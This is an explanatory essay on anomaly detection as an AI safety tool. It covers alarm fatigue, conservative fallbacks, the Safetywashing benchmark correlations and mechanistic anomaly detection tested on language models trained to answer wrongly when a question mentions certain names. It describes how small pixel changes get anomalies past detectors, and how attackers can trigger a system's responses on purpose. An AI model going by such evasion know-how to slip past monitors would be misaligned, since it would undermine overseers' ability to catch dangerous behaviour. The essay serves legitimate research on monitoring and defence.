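Computing a score such as the MSP adds almost no delay for a single image, but responding to a flag often takes longer. A doctor can review a flagged scan an hour later, but a car at 100 kilometres per hour covers 28 metres every second. Misuse can also consist of many requests that are suspicious only in combination, so the alarm may come after some of the harm has been done.

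A service that received a million inputs a day would have about 95,000 false alarms to review at the 9.5% false alarm rate of the CIFAR-10 detector after outlier exposure. Reviewing them at one a minute would be a full day's work for about 200 people.

Operators who see mostly false alarms may start to ignore them, a problem known as alarm fatigue. In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues therefore called for detectors that catch most anomalies and raise few false alarms. Hendrycks and Mazeika list reduced alarm fatigue as one benefit of better detectors. That is true when a better detector replaces a worse one, but adding one to a system that had none will increase the number of alarms.

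*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* anticipated other difficulties with asking a person. An agent may be unsure about too many actions for anyone to check, or may need to act before anyone can answer. When the output is complex, it may not be clear what to ask. The agent also needs something safe to do while it waits.

A conservative fallback avoids the wait. For example, designers can program a robot helicopter to gain altitude whenever it gets too close to the ground. Amodei and colleagues point out that such rules work well if only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them. This is a problem for anomaly detection, which is attractive mainly because it might catch dangers nobody anticipated, and the fallback would have to be safe in those situations too.

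Some systems have no action that is always safe. Stopping is sensible for a car in a car park but may cause a collision on a motorway. A grid controller can do harm by supplying too much power or too little. One approach is to keep the system in states from which it can recover. A quadcopter high above the ground can try an uncertain manoeuvre because a person or another program has time to rescue it. Amodei and colleagues mention reachability analysis, which computes the states a system could reach, as a possible basis for cautious policies. In 2016 they knew of no work that had combined such methods with the detection of OOD failures.

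A system can sometimes respond by gathering more information. A robot that cannot recognize speech in a noisy room can move closer to the speaker, and one whose prediction about a chemical reaction is uncertain can try the reaction first under controlled conditions. Frequent false alarms matter much less when the response takes so little effort.

Attackers make both detection and response harder. Chen and colleagues showed that small pixel changes can get almost every anomaly past a detector trained with outlier exposure. An attacker who knows how a system responds to anomalies could also trigger that response on purpose, for instance by putting a strange but harmless object in front of a car that stops for anything unfamiliar.

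### Whether better detection is just greater capability

Hendrycks and Mazeika want researchers to show that a method improves safety more than it improves general capabilities. If larger and more accurate models automatically became better at detecting anomalies, safety researchers would have less reason to work on the problem. Hendrycks and Mazeika compared ImageNet classifiers and found that anomaly detection improved with accuracy among ordinary models, but some methods improved detection without a matching rise in accuracy.

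The Berkeley methods differ by this standard. Fine-tuning with outlier exposure left the CIFAR-10 classifier's error rate almost unchanged, so its better detection did not come from better classification. Hendrycks and Mazeika describe self-supervised learning and pretraining as capability methods that also help with safety goals. Those methods do improve detection, but developers would probably have adopted pretraining anyway.

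Ren, Basart and colleagues, including Hendrycks, tested many safety benchmarks for this kind of overlap in *Safetywashing* (2024). The title refers to presenting gains in capability as progress on safety. They combined 12 capability benchmarks into a single score for each language model, then measured how closely the ranking by that score matched the ranking on each safety benchmark. The correlation was 81% for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, but −31% for resistance to human-written jailbreak prompts.

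*Safetywashing* does not cover anomaly detection, which Ren and colleagues list among the areas without well-established benchmarks. That is surprising for image classification, where the OpenOOD benchmark already existed, but fairer for chat models. The paper therefore does not settle whether progress in OOD detection is separate from capability.

Its closest results concern calibration, and they depend on the measure. The root mean square calibration error had a correlation with accuracy of only 20% for chat models and 15% for image models. The correlations were 96% and 99% for the Brier score, which averages the squared difference between predicted probabilities and actual outcomes. The Brier score also rewards accuracy. Suppose one model always reports 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time, while another always reports 95% and is right 90% of the time. Counting only the predicted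 class, the first has a Brier score of 0.24 and the second has a better (lower) score of 0.09, even though only the first is perfectly calibrated.

AUROC can mix accuracy and detection in a similar way. Krumpl and colleagues found that the MSP separates anomalies from correctly classified images much better than from misclassified ones (an AUROC of 90.7% compared with 67.7%). If both figures stayed the same while accuracy rose from 75% to 85%, the overall AUROC would rise from 85.0% to 87.3%, even though the detector was no better on either group. In practice other things change too, and they found almost no link between accuracy and detection among their more accurate networks.

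Ren and colleagues note that OOD researchers commonly compare methods on the same model, which largely avoids this problem. They doubt that such customs last once a benchmark becomes popular, because using a stronger model is an easy way to raise the score. For example, Fort and colleagues used a large pretrained network to set their record on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10.

### Looking for unusual causes inside the model

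An input can look ordinary and still lead a model to its answer in an unusual way. Suppose a loan model normally approves applicants based on income, but has also learned to approve anyone whose application contains a certain phrase. If the phrase is ordinary, neither the application nor the approval looks strange. Mechanistic anomaly detection, which Paul Christiano proposed in 2022, looks for unusual internal causes of an output instead of unusual inputs.

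In mechanistic anomaly detection, a developer records a model's internal activity on trusted examples and flags later cases in which the activity is very different. This does not require anyone to understand the model completely. It also does not assume a particular kind of trigger, such as a rare word, as the related field of backdoor detection usually does.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested the idea on models they had trained to behave in two ways. The models learned to answer correctly when a question mentioned a character with one of 16 "Alice-like" names, and to use a faulty rule of thumb when the character had one of 16 "Bob-like" names. The questions covered arithmetic, city populations, sentiment and several other subjects.

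The trusted data contained only easy questions with Alice-like names. The test used hard questions and names absent from the trusted data. The detector had to flag the Bob-like cases but accept hard questions that the model answered in the normal way, so it could not succeed by flagging everything unfamiliar.

Some detectors used only the trusted data, as a detector must if it is to catch dangerous behaviour the first time it occurs. Others could also use the unlabelled test data, as in a lower-stakes setting where developers improve a detector as problems turn up. The second group did modestly better. The table gives the average AUROC for four of these detectors, all based on the model's internal activations. The last two columns separate questions where the faulty rule and the correct method give the same answer from those where they give different answers.

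| Model | Score | All questions | Same answer | Different answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Quantum entropy | 93.6% | 92.6% | 96.4% |
| Mistral 7B | Likelihood ratio | 82.8% | 84.6% | 80.0% |
| Mistral 7B | Gaussian mixture | 77.8% | 80.1% | 74.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Quantum entropy | 79.1% | 80.6% | 76.6% |

The quantum entropy score combines the distance from the average of the trusted data with the directions in which the test data vary unusually. The likelihood ratio compares a Gaussian fitted to the trusted data with one fitted to the test data.

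The "same answer" column is the most interesting because the answer itself contains no clue, so the detectors must be picking up something else inside the model. This could be the faulty rule or the type of name. An earlier version of the test used only "Alice" and "Bob". When Johnston and colleagues added more names, detection improved only on modular addition and often got much worse on other datasets, which suggests that the earlier detectors had relied partly on the names. Using new names in the test makes it harder for detectors to rely on them but may not prevent it, since the model had learned during fine-tuning which names belong together.

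No detector worked for every model and task. On subjects other than arithmetic, the average AUROCs for Llama were all below 80%, and many were close to chance. The detectors also tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets. The correlation between the Mahalanobis distance and a method based on nearby training points was 0.97. Combining such detectors would therefore add little protection. Johnston and colleagues conclude that the technique may be useful when the stakes are low, but that it needs better detectors and tests before anyone relies on it when the stakes are high.

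*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) identifies a more basic obstacle. Researchers need a way to divide a network into mechanisms before they can notice an unusual one. Current methods based on sparse dictionary learning can show which internal features are active, but not which of the network's computations produced them. The experiments by Johnston and colleagues mostly measure unusual activity, which is only indirect evidence of an unusual mechanism.

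### Monitoring in practice

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a literature review, reports that in most studies the goal of monitoring is to maintain a model's performance and overall quality, a more modest aim than that of the 2022 risk analysis. Anomaly detection is one part of data monitoring, alongside checks for gradual drift and poor data quality. The review describes simple statistical and distance-based methods as lightweight and easy to interpret, and hand-written rules as useful where an application has special requirements. For example, a rule that flags a patient's age of 430 is anomaly detection in this sense and does not require a neural network.

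For vehicles and robots, *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) distinguishes traditional monitors from those that check a learned model. A traditional monitor applies fixed rules to measurements such as speed and distance, for example by braking when an obstacle is too close. Such rules are hard to write for raw image pixels, so anomaly detectors could help there. According to the survey, this use has received little research attention, and traditional monitors remain indispensable.

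Johnston and colleagues report that Bai and colleagues used outlier detection in 2022 to reject harmful or unusual requests while fine-tuning a language model. Bai's group used a simplified form of the relative Mahalanobis distance as its score. When Johnston and colleagues tried a version of this score on their own models, it did worse than the ordinary Mahalanobis distance. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* describes content moderation as already in use and monitoring a model's internal activity as something developers could add.
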